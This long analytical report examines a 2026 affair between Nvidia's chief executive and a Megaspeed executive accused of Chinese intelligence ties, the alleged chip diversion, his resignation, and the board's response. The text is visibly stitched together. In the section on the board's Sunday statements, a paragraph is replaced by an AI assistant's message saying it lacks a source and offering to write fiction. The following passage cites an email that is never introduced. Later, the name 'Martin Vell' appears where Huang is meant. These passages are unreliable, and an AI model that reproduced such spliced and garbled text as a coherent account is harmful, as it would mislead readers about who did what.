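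The 2023 date matters as much as the money. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner that November, seven months before Alice Huang got Jensen Huang to join her at a Taipei bar. If they already knew each other in 2023, a personal connection could have helped Megaspeed get that status. The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 November that Kang Wei, who insiders say really ran the company, had known Huang for more than a decade. But "facilitated" is vague, and Megaspeed also had more than $2 billion of Alibaba's money behind it in early 2024, which would have interested any supplier.

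The Information then published *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*. It cited three people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that companies tied to her had recently invested in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company known for strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The article calls Jensen Huang Nvidia's "former CEO", so it apparently came out just after he resigned on 12 November, too late to have contributed to his resignation. The figures of $7.5 billion and 240,000 chips come from the article published two days earlier and describe her network's entire trade, not DeepSeek's share.

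An investment and a promise do not prove that anything was delivered. It is also unclear whether her companies were offering to rent DeepSeek time on chips abroad, which was generally legal in early November, or to supply the chips themselves, which would have been diversion.

Reports that DeepSeek had obtained banned chips were already a year old. In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had supplied it with Nvidia's Blackwell processors for an upcoming model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes the route:

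1. A data centre in a country where Nvidia could sell the chips installed them.
2. Companies that develop server equipment inspected the installation.
3. Once it had passed, someone dismantled the machines and shipped them to China.

The Information did not specify the countries. If the smuggling worked this way, a site visit like the ones Nvidia made to Megaspeed would have found nothing wrong, as long as it came before the dismantling. Nvidia said at the time that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it would pursue any tip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

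The Wall Street Journal reported a similar account from insiders, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. They said DeepSeek first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results too poor, and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was telling investors that he wanted to shift toward Chinese chips. Two people told The Information that Liang had made training on more domestic chips a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026 (*DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). DeepSeek might still have welcomed an investor who could offer Nvidia chips, especially if Huawei was late.

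### What the agencies made of the intelligence

On 24 November, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a classified briefing to staff of the two congressional intelligence committees. Deutscher draws on accounts in the Times and the Journal. The briefers "did not dispute" that Alice Huang had gathered information for China, but they had no evidence that the ministry had directed her to start the affair. They did not believe she had passed on any "intelligence of significance". They described Kang as "more significant", an asset who was often in touch with the ministry. They left out the most sensitive intelligence on Kang and did not provide Rubio's memo, which the staff then requested.

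Reuters reported the next day that the agencies agreed on the underlying facts but disagreed about what they meant. Two people briefed on the intelligence told Banco that the FBI, which handles counterintelligence cases, did not think it showed she was an officer or an asset. The CIA said the intelligence did not clearly show her holding sensitive national security information or passing it to China, but that new evidence might emerge. Other officials thought her contact with the ministry was itself a sign of cooperation. The National Security Council had held no cabinet-level meeting on the matter, and officials had not formally debated their differences before Huang resigned.

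Some of this disagreement may be about what "asset" means. Someone who gathers information for a spy service would ordinarily be called an asset, so the FBI must either use a stricter test, such as formal recruitment and instructions, or doubt that she gathered anything. "Did not dispute" is also weaker than "confirmed", since briefers sometimes leave a statement unchallenged because they are not free to discuss it.

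The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, then spoke on the record at a defence conference on 5 December. He "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence, according to the Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026) reports that he also said Huang should have disclosed the relationship.

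On 8 December the Times reported that several other current and former Megaspeed executives had also been in contact with the ministry and that some may have been assets, according to *Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China’s Spy Agency, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026). The Times cited officials with direct knowledge of the intelligence reports, who did not name the executives or disclose what they had discussed. Analysts were examining whether the founders had set up Megaspeed to acquire advanced chips for Chinese companies, but they had found no evidence that the ministry created it as a front. Megaspeed said it was investigating and cooperating with the US government, and Nvidia declined to comment.

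### How strong the public evidence is

These reports contain four separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Unnamed officials, Rubio's memo, and Ratcliffe as far as "ties" go | Fairly strong for contact, disputed for recruitment |
| Huang knew | No official quoted in these reports | None |
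| Secrets passed | Unnamed officials, who disagree with one another | Weak |
| Barred customers obtained chips | Huang's testimony, unnamed insiders and officials | Strong in general, moderate for Megaspeed, thin for DeepSeek through her companies |

Most of the articles about her alleged spying rely on the same few intelligence reports, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. The best reason to believe the contact happened is that officials who disagree about everything else accept it. Ratcliffe's remarks also support it, because he had little to gain by contradicting Trump, who had appointed him and had been saying that nobody had proved she was a spy.

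The CIA attributes the contact to a Chinese law that requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, treats Ratcliffe's emphasis on that law as evidence against those who doubt she was a spy. But the law applies to every Chinese citizen who deals with Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether she was a willing agent or a businesswoman who answered questions because refusing would be dangerous. Geraghty also points out that Ratcliffe had discussed her with the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in Congress and on its intelligence committees, and argues that he would have had little reason to if she had never endangered national security. But by then the head of the world's most valuable chipmaker had briefly lost his job over the affair, so congressional leaders would have wanted to hear about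 it even if the CIA thought she was harmless.

The dates suggest that the ministry took an interest in someone who already had access. In November the Times reported that her contacts with one of its officers ran from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, according to Kurunç. By spring 2025 she had known Huang for at least a year, and Megaspeed had already received well over $1 billion of equipment. This fits the briefers' statement that they had no evidence the ministry had ordered the affair. But the spring 2025 start date may only reflect when the Americans started watching her. Their surveillance had gone on for "at least a year" by November 2026 and could easily have missed earlier meetings.

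Tatlow and Feng doubt the story for a different reason. Megaspeed's assets grew from almost nothing to nearly $3 billion in two years, and a competent spy service tries to avoid the questions such growth raises. Someone in the chip business told them, "The Israelis would never do it so badly." They also ask why Megaspeed would pass chips to China while Beijing was impounding hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong, as Reuters reported on 5 November.

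Megaspeed's finances are a good argument against the idea that the ministry built the company, for which officials say they have no evidence, but a much weaker one against the idea that it approached the people running an existing company. A business buying huge numbers of American chips would have been an obvious one to approach, however conspicuous it was. The impounded chips are also weaker evidence than they look, because most of Megaspeed's known purchases came before Beijing told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's products, and a Chinese customer could use servers in Malaysia without importing anything. Tatlow and Feng themselves say she may have served several interests at once, finding processors for Chinese buyers while informing for the state.

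No public evidence suggests that Huang knew of any spying. In an opening statement to House members on 1 December, quoted in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), he said that he had not believed she was an asset or a spy. He also said that he had never had a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning officials can give someone whom a foreign service may be targeting. Two days later he repeated under oath that he had no evidence she was a spy, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and its article favours those who doubt the allegations, but it quotes Huang directly. If he is right about the briefing, the government watched her for a year or more and told the president, but never warned Huang, even though she was close to him.

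NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. This does not contradict his denial, because someone can suspect a customer of breaking export rules without imagining that one of its executives talks to a spy agency. But it does make it harder to accept Rizzo's suggestion that she was just another of the thousands of business people Huang meets.

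The claim that secrets were passed is the vaguest, partly because "secrets" can mean several things. Nvidia's customers routinely learn about prices, delivery dates and technical requirements. Unreleased chip designs would be trade secrets, and classified government information would be more serious. Jensen Huang has a security clearance, so he may have had access to classified information. He said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information about Nvidia or anything else. The CIA's view and the November briefing are broadly consistent with that, although in December the Times still described her as suspected of stealing secrets from Nvidia.

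But his denial covers only what he knowingly told her. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator, asked whether he still used the phone and laptop that Alice Huang could access. He said that he had new devices, had returned the old ones to Nvidia and would "love to cooperate" with a forensic examination. An examination might show whether anyone had copied files or installed spyware, but it could not recover conversations. Those may have been what a foreign intelligence service wanted most, because he regularly spoke to Trump.

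Huang himself has given the best evidence that Nvidia's chips reached barred customers. Nvidia had denied for years that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China, and as late as 29 October it said it had "debunked" such claims about Megaspeed. On 3 December Huang told senators that he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside them. This admission went against his own interests, and it settles the general question of whether smuggling was happening about as well as testimony can.

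He did not say that Megaspeed was responsible. In his 1 December statement he had said that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of Reuters' sources said the CIA's reporting dealt mainly with Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed and its diversion of chips, which many officials considered a greater threat than the affair. If that is accurate, the CIA treats the diversion as fact, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders verify it.

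Huang's testimony also casts doubt on Nvidia's earlier defence of Megaspeed. At some point after he learned of the investigation, Nvidia became aware that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Four months later, Nvidia officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed had raised no red flags, though its reluctance to have its chips inspected would seem to be one.

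The ban did not stop the supply either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 Blackwell systems from Aivres at about $3.2 million each, or nearly $800 million in total. The closeness of the two totals could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Megaspeed got round Nvidia's ban within weeks by ordering from a server maker that already had the chips or could still buy them.

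## From the board's inquiry to the resignation, 8 to 12 November

For ten days after The New York Times' first report, Nvidia's directors left the denials to Huang and the company's spokesman. Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026) describes a board dominated by Huang's friends, business partners and long-time investors, who were reluctant to act on the reports or even comment on them. People inside the company had asked him about infidelity as early as late 2025, and he had kept denying it.

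Jensen Huang stopped denying that his relationship with Alice Huang had been romantic after 6 November, when the Financial Times cited US officials who said it had been. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and board secretary, confronted him at his house, and he confessed. According to Bloomberg, most directors still did not want to take a public position until Teter told them they had to act.

Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, had good reason to push. Huang had recently told Bloomberg that the relationship was "completely normal and not unusual", and Nvidia had publicly denied the spying report. Teter now knew that Huang's account was false and that investors might still be relying on it. If Nvidia had kept quiet and the truth had come out later, shareholders could have sued over what the company knew and when.

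### Two statements on a Sunday

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. A committee of independent directors (board members outside management with no material tie to the company) would oversee it, with help from outside lawyers. The board said that Huang supported the investigation and would cooperate, and that the investigation would examine "all available information".

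The board also said that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang and his leadership team. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) objected that the directors had vouched for him before they hired anyone to investigate. The criticism is fair, because although "no reason to believe" may have been literally true when the directors had barely started looking, it showed the future investigators what answer their clients expected. In the board's defence, markets were about to open for the week, and announcing an inquiry without expressing support for Huang might have looked like a verdict against him.

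The statement was also narrow. By calling Huang a "target", the board cast him as a possible victim. It did not mention Alice Huang, Megaspeed or the alleged diversion of chips, or say whether the inquiry would cover any breach of company rules by Jensen Huang.

I don't have a source for Jensen Huang's resignation or the events around it, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If you share the company's statements or news coverage, I can write it from those. I could also write it about a fictional executive and company.

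On the security concerns, he said only that he supported the inquiry, would cooperate fully and was committed to protecting Nvidia and the country. He did not accept or reject the claim that Alice Huang was a spy.

News reports treated the email as an admission of the affair with Alice Huang, which fits what Bloomberg says he had told Teter. But he named nobody in it. He didn't say when the infidelity took place, whether it involved one person or several, or whether it had any connection with Nvidia's business. The email therefore remained accurate three days later, when a second relationship came to light, but it now looked incomplete.

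### What Joon Kim could investigate

On Tuesday 10 November Nvidia (2026) announced in a single sentence that the board's independent members had retained Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the investigation. Kim had been acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the office that handles federal prosecutions in Manhattan. The company gave no timetable or terms of reference and did not promise to publish the findings.

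In an inquiry like this, the lawyers work for the directors who hire them. Those directors set the scope and receive the findings, and the chief executive stays out of their meetings on the subject. Managers should not see drafts, sit in on interviews or choose which files the lawyers get. The lawyers usually start by ordering staff to preserve documents and copying the phones and computers of the people involved before anyone can delete anything. Nvidia had a further reason to use outside lawyers, because its general counsel had heard Huang's confession and was now a witness.

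Kim's team could read company email, calendars, travel claims and the logs that record who opened confidential design files. It could check the sales records to find out who had approved Megaspeed as a partner, whether Huang had intervened in its orders, and why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. It could also interview employees, who could lose their jobs if they refused. Nvidia had the old phone and laptop that Huang says he returned.

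Private lawyers cannot compel outsiders to talk, so Alice Huang, her associate Kang Wei and Megaspeed could all ignore them. Nor can they demand the government's intercepts, which are secret. Kim was therefore well placed to find out whether Jensen Huang had done favours for a customer, but would struggle to find out whom Alice Huang worked for, which was closer to what the board had said it was investigating.

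The resignation also made the investigation harder. Nvidia could order Huang to answer questions while he was chief executive, but after 11 November the investigators had to rely on his promise to cooperate.

The inquiry's independence from Huang's influence is debatable. All ten other directors counted as independent, but Nasdaq's tests for that look mainly at jobs, payments and family ties, and don't exclude old friends. Courts in Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, sometimes consider close friendship when shareholders sue. YAC News pointed out that Harvey Jones, who became chair on 11 November, sat on the committees that handle investigations. Jones had been a director since 1993, the year Huang co-founded the company. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (2026), the board had no chair and Nvidia had no compliance chief when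 the board hired Kim, which left no obvious person to stand between the investigators and management.

The directors' own conduct was also at issue. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the board's oversight of export compliance in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published on its website. She cited Huang's public claim that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and an allegation by Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through smuggling and South-East Asian intermediaries. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, so its figure warrants some scepticism. But the letter had put the directors on notice. A thorough inquiry into Megaspeed would have had to cover what they did about such warnings, so even directors who were independent of management would have been examining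 their own conduct.

### The second relationship

On Wednesday 11 November The New York Times reported that Huang had also had an extramarital relationship with an Nvidia vice-president who reported directly to him. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang said to have had relationship with Nvidia executive* (2026) carries the report, which relies on five unnamed people who had worked at the company. Two of them said a video showed the pair being affectionate at a hotel in San Jose during an Nvidia conference that March. The New York Times had not seen the video.

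When a reporter phoned him, Huang said, "I don't think you should be talking to me directly," and hung up, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor the executive responded to the newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang now accused of affair with Nvidia executive* also mentions an alleged attempt at a cover-up. Five sources are a reasonable basis for such a story, though former colleagues may all have heard the same rumour. In his email, Huang admitted infidelity in general terms, but he had not publicly admitted this relationship when he resigned.

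Espionage aside, a chief executive who has a relationship with a subordinate has power over that person's pay, promotion and assignments, so the subordinate may not feel free to refuse him or to end the relationship. Colleagues may suspect favouritism even if there is none, and the company may face claims of harassment or retaliation. Huang was unusually involved in pay, and Bloomberg says he took an interest in the packages of even the most junior employees. He was almost certainly involved in decisions about a vice-president who reported to him.

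None of this depends on what the other person did with any information, or on classified evidence. The directors could not establish on a Wednesday night whether Alice Huang was an intelligence asset, but they could ask Huang whether he had slept with someone he managed.

Under Nvidia's code of conduct, employees must "avoid situations where our actions create conflict", including "personal relationships", and the company must investigate reports of misconduct promptly. Many American companies forbid managers to have relationships with people who report to them. The wording the Times quoted from Nvidia's code is looser, and a manager could arguably comply by disclosing the relationship and giving up authority over the other person. That would be hard for a chief executive, because everyone in the company ultimately works for him. If Huang disclosed nothing and went on supervising the executive,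 he broke the rule on any ordinary reading.

The same words arguably also covered Alice Huang. She was an executive of a large customer at a time when Nvidia's chips were scarce, and a romance between buyer and seller is a plain conflict of interest. By 8 November the general counsel had Jensen Huang's confession, and the board could have announced an inquiry into that conflict alone. Instead it announced one about foreign intelligence and expressed confidence in him. So the board was slower to act on the code than a plain reading would suggest, at least until the second report.

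### The night of 11 November

The Wall Street Journal reported that day that the board was preparing to oust Huang, citing people familiar with the matter. A separate source told Reuters that the directors were meeting that day, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that the directors were considering his removal. Bloomberg had reported that the board was working with an outside firm to identify replacements, which suggests that some directors were at least preparing for his departure.

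The directors met remotely, late into the night. Bloomberg reports that Huang was left with no choice but to resign and cut all ties with the company (though he presumably kept his shares). It described his surrender as "unconditional". A person familiar with the situation said that he had lost his usual energy and started saying things like "whatever" and "I don't care".

Most of the people behind these accounts have a stake in how the story sounds. Directors who had backed Huang on Sunday would want to look decisive by Thursday. But the sources agree that his removal was under serious discussion, and Huang's later behaviour supports them. By 17 November he was saying he would be "honored" to return (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Someone who had freely decided to leave would be unlikely to offer to come back within a week.

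The Next Web notes that the bylaws let a majority of the 11 directors remove the chief executive with or without cause, so the board could have dismissed Huang with six votes. But Huang was also a director, and Delaware law generally leaves the removal of directors to shareholders. He could have kept his board seat after being dismissed unless the shareholders voted him off. A resignation from every post took him off the board as well and spared both sides a public firing. The directors therefore needed Huang to agree to resign, even though they held most of the power that night.

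EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026) relays a New York Times report that President Trump urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation. The report cites two people briefed on a call. The call seems to have been with Huang, so the directors may not have heard Trump's case directly.

### What Nvidia announced, and what it left out

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, "effective immediately", according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file about major events. Early on Thursday 12 November, The Next Web was still reporting that no decision had emerged, and traders in New York were guessing whether he would keep his job. The news was out by shortly after nine, before the market opened, as the time on Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026)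 shows.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director. The company made Colette Kress, its finance chief, interim chief executive, appointed a chair, and kept its quarterly results scheduled for 17 November. Four days before the resignation, the board had expressed confidence in "Jensen and his leadership team". Jones now expressed "full confidence in Colette and the leadership team".

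Nvidia gave no reason for the departure. It did not mention the affairs, Alice Huang or the code of conduct, or say whether Kim's inquiry, announced two days before, would continue. The company thanked Huang for "immeasurable contributions" but did not quote him, as Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. Departing chief executives usually provide a quotation, and Huang was rarely reluctant to speak.

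US securities rules required Nvidia to report Huang's resignation as chief executive, but not the reason for it. They do require an explanation when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. Nvidia reported no such disagreement, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account that Huang had stopped fighting. The filing also disclosed no severance pay.

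Other boards have been more open. When Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in 2018, Intel said that he had broken its rules through a past relationship with an employee. Nvidia's directors may have given no reason because Kim had only just started, and a stated reason could have prejudged the findings or given Huang grounds to dispute them. They may also have wanted to protect the executive, whom the press had already named. Whatever the motive, giving no reason made it easier for the board to take Huang back on 23 November, because it had no formal finding of wrongdoing to withdraw.

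### Why he left

The changes between Sunday 8 November and Wednesday 11 November are the best evidence about the cause. On Sunday the directors stood by Huang, even though the spying reports were already public and he had confessed to Teter and apologised to the whole company, but by Wednesday they were ready to remove him.

The spying allegations therefore seem unlikely to have been enough by themselves. They had become somewhat worse on 10 November, when The Information reported on the chips that Alice Huang's network had obtained, but its DeepSeek report apparently came out only after he had resigned. Kim is also unlikely to have found anything decisive, since Nvidia had announced his hiring only the day before. But without the spying story, there would have been no inquiry and much less press interest in Jensen Huang's private life, and the directors could more easily have dealt with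 a workplace affair quietly.

The second relationship fits the timing best. The Times published its report and the board accepted the resignation on the same day. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein who considered Huang almost inseparable from the company, thought the involvement of a subordinate had made it "much tougher" for the directors to keep him, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). The subordinate's involvement also removed the board's best argument for waiting. Directors could reasonably say they needed an investigation to judge a spying claim, but this was an ordinary workplace conduct question, and Nvidia's own code committed the company to prompt action on those.

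The relationship is difficult to separate from the damage it did to Martin Vell's credibility. He had denied infidelity inside the company for about a year and confessed only after the press had the story. If the newspaper's sources are right, his apology then left out a second relationship. No account reveals what he told the directors before they declared their confidence in him. If he had told them only about the first relationship, they learned from a newspaper that he had let them vouch for him without knowing about the second. An inquiry that depended on his cooperation would also have looked much less promising.

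More may have come out that night. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Huang had had a relationship with another Nvidia employee, whom it did not name. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal*, notes that the report appeared only after the board had accepted his resignation, so the published story can't have caused it. But reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, and any sensible director would have asked Huang on Wednesday whether there was anyone else. Outsiders probably underrate lost trust more than any other explanation, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

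The falling share price is a weaker explanation for the board's action than it looks. Mills and Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia sinks after report implicates CEO Jensen Huang in 2nd affair*, put the loss in market value since the first spying reports at nearly $1 trillion, which the board could not ignore. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) notes that the effect of the leadership change is hard to separate from wider worries about the value of AI companies. Some of the selling on 11 November also followed the report that the board was about to remove Huang, and the next day Bernstein halved its target price for the shares from $400 to $200. Investors disliked the scandal, but many were at least as afraid of losing Huang, so the market reaction gave the directors reasons to keep him as well as to act.

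Politics also gave the directors reasons both for Huang to leave and for him to stay. The Republican leaders of three House committees had asked him to attend a closed-door briefing about his dealings with Alice Huang. The directors could expect months of hearings, which would be easier for the company if he no longer ran it. But the committee leaders had asked for a briefing, not his resignation, and the president reportedly wanted him to stay.

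Less than two weeks later, Trump lobbied the board itself and got his way. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) describes directors who provided little counterweight to Huang and his allies. That description doesn't fit the night of 11 November very well, when the same directors pushed Huang out within hours of a newspaper report. But they reinstated him on 23 November, although the reported relationship with a subordinate was no less serious by then, so they cannot have regarded it as an absolute bar to running Nvidia. On the 11th, they seem to have decided that they could no longer defend him that week, which is a much easier judgement to reverse.

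## Nvidia under interim leadership, 12 to 22 November

On 12 November Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. Nvidia said she would hold both roles until it named a permanent successor. Before joining Nvidia she had spent nearly 25 years in finance roles at companies including Cisco and Microsoft. The announcement put no limits on her powers, so formally she had the same powers Huang had held as chief executive. In practice an interim chief executive has less influence, because anyone who dislikes a decision can wait for the next one to take over. Nvidia also did not announce a board seat for her, though Huang had always had one.

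Holding both jobs also removed a check. American law requires a company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify the quarterly accounts. One person may sign in both capacities, but then no separate chief executive reviews the finance chief's work, and the board's audit committee has to do more.

If press reports are right, Kress had not been especially powerful under Huang. *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had "belittled" her in a meeting that summer, calling her a "reporting CFO" who was not qualified to advise him on the hardest decisions. The New York Times reported that she had clashed with his daughter Madison Huang, who acted as his chief of staff, and with Madison's husband, Nico Caprez, who was influential in Nvidia's dealmaking. Money was probably one cause of the conflict,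 since CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026) says she often pushed back against Huang's riskier AI bets. People on both sides had reasons to talk to reporters while the top job was open, so the details need some caution.

### A separate chair

Harvey Jones, the new chair, runs an investment firm called Square Wave Ventures. Nvidia had never had a chair before his appointment in November, which gave one director the job of running the board. At many American companies, appointing a separate chair takes that title away from the chief executive, but Huang had never held it.

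A chair normally calls board meetings, sets the agenda, leads the directors' appraisal of the chief executive and speaks for them in public. Nvidia did not list Jones's powers, and a chair usually has one vote, like any other director. But the post might matter because it makes someone outside management responsible for raising awkward subjects. In early November, it had taken the general counsel, Tim Teter, who worked for Huang, to push the directors into acting.

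More immediately, Jones could run the search to fill the job permanently, which Kress could hardly do as a plausible candidate. Jones could also speak for the company about Huang, which spared Kress from judging the man she had worked under for 13 years. It is less clear whether Jones was distant enough from Huang to supervise him, since they had served on the board together for 33 years. Nvidia's *Board of Directors* page still listed Jones as chair on 23 November, the day Huang returned.

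### The search, and why there was no heir

The directors were considering a temporary chief before the resignation became public, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *Who could replace Jensen Huang?* (2026). The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026) reports that by 17 November they had hired Heidrick & Struggles, a large executive search firm, to find a permanent one. The board would consider insiders and outsiders. Jones said that the next chief executive must navigate "advanced silicon technologies and national security dynamics", a description that does not seem to fit a finance specialist.

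Among internal candidates, analysts favoured Kress and Ian Buck. Cameron (2026), in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*, explains Buck's appeal by noting that he joined Nvidia in 2004, created CUDA and now runs the business that sells to the largest data-centre operators. Buck was on the earnings call on 17 November but did not speak. An analyst quoted in AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026) called this "an informal audition" and warned against reading a decision into it.

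Scribner (2026), in *11 names to watch in the Jensen Huang succession search*, listed four people at Nvidia, among them the co-founder Chris Malachowsky, and seven others. The outsiders included:

- Lisa Su of AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs
- Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm
- Pat Gelsinger, formerly of Intel
- Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud
- Tim Cook and Johny Srouji of Apple

On the day of the announcement, Trump also named a favourite, Cook, writing that there was "only one man to take his place". Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s next CEO*, saw the choice as one between technical leadership and seasoned management. Su is a fair example of the first and Cook of the second. But these lists came from analysts, prediction markets, reporters and politicians, so they are poor evidence of whom the directors wanted.

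Nobody on the lists was an obvious heir, largely because of how Huang ran the company. He had 36 direct reports according to *36 direct reports, no heir apparent* (Wahba, 2026) and 60 according to *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit* (Tully, 2026), though the two figures may date from different years. Either is far more than most chief executives have. At a conventional company, the directors can watch how a chief operating officer or the head of a big division runs something close to a whole business. At Nvidia, dozens of executives each ran one part of the company and took their disagreements to Huang, so the directors had little chance to see anyone else settle them.

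John Coffee, a corporate governance scholar at Columbia Law School, told Cameron that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". But preparing a successor is the board's job, and former chief executives whom Tully interviewed called the lack of a plan "preposterous". Boards often defer to founders. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University, quoted in Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026), said that people come to think a founder who is also chief executive "can't be touched".

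Huang defended the arrangement at a staff meeting on 24 November, the day after his return. Slashdot's *Tuesday Jensen Huang Said Nvidia Doesn't Need a Succession Plan* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that he said Nvidia did not need succession planning the way a normal company does, because several capable leaders already ran its different parts. 24matins' *Nvidia : Jensen Huang refuse de préparer sa succession* (2026) reports that he argued a formal plan would only create needless hierarchy.

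This idea has some merit. Jay Aldebert, a business adviser interviewed in Silverman (2026), *Who could replace Jensen Haung as Nvidia CEO?*, also thought that Nvidia should share the responsibilities among a team rather than look for another Huang. But Aldebert wanted to stop the company being "hostage to one individual". Under Huang's version, Nvidia would still depend on him, because he decides whenever the team disagrees. It also doesn't identify who would replace him if he left again, which was a realistic possibility after that November.

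### The new export-control committee

On 17 November, a few hours before reporting its results, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its members are Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice-chair of Goldman Sachs, who chairs it; Stephen Neal, a lawyer; and John Dabiri, a professor of aeronautics and mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology. None of them made a career in export controls, and the committee is to hire independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

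The permanent committee oversees Nvidia's national security policies, its compliance with export controls and the risks in its global trade. It must meet at least once a quarter, partly in sessions without managers. Its most useful power is probably that Nvidia's existing National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team now report directly to it, as well as to the chief executive on daily business. Nvidia did not say that the committee could veto a sale or a customer.

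The new arrangement might fill a gap that the Megaspeed case exposed. Nvidia officials were still vouching for Megaspeed four months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. At the time, Nvidia had no board committee devoted to export controls, and Huang was personally close to a Megaspeed executive. A compliance officer with doubts about Megaspeed would have had good reason to hesitate before taking them to him. Under the new arrangement, that officer could take them to three directors with no managers in the room.

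However, quarterly meetings are slow for this trade. Megaspeed's first $1 billion of hardware arrived within about three months, and a committee on the minimum schedule might have met once in that time. Closer supervision of Nvidia's direct customers would not have caught everything either, because Megaspeed bought mostly through Aivres.

The directors also had a legal reason to act. Delaware's courts expect a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the legal risks most central to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because the board had no committee for food safety. Export controls are about as central to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, and the directors had already received Senator Warren's letter about the controls. A committee founded in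 November 2026 helps the directors defend against future complaints of this kind, but does little about existing ones.

### Products, suppliers, customers and staff

Nvidia's public business carried on much as before. On 16 November, four days after the resignation, the company introduced a set of AI models called Nemotron for Science and expanded its line of Vera processors. Staff must have prepared both launches while Huang was still in charge.

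The same is true of most of what Kress could report on 17 November. The largest cloud companies had put Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia had set its product plans through Feynman, its 2028 generation, and its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. It also reported record revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

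Kress said that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us". She named only one partner, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, whose leaders visited Nvidia's offices that week. TSMC would have had to deal with whoever ran such a large customer, so the visit is better evidence of the relationship's importance than of confidence in Kress.

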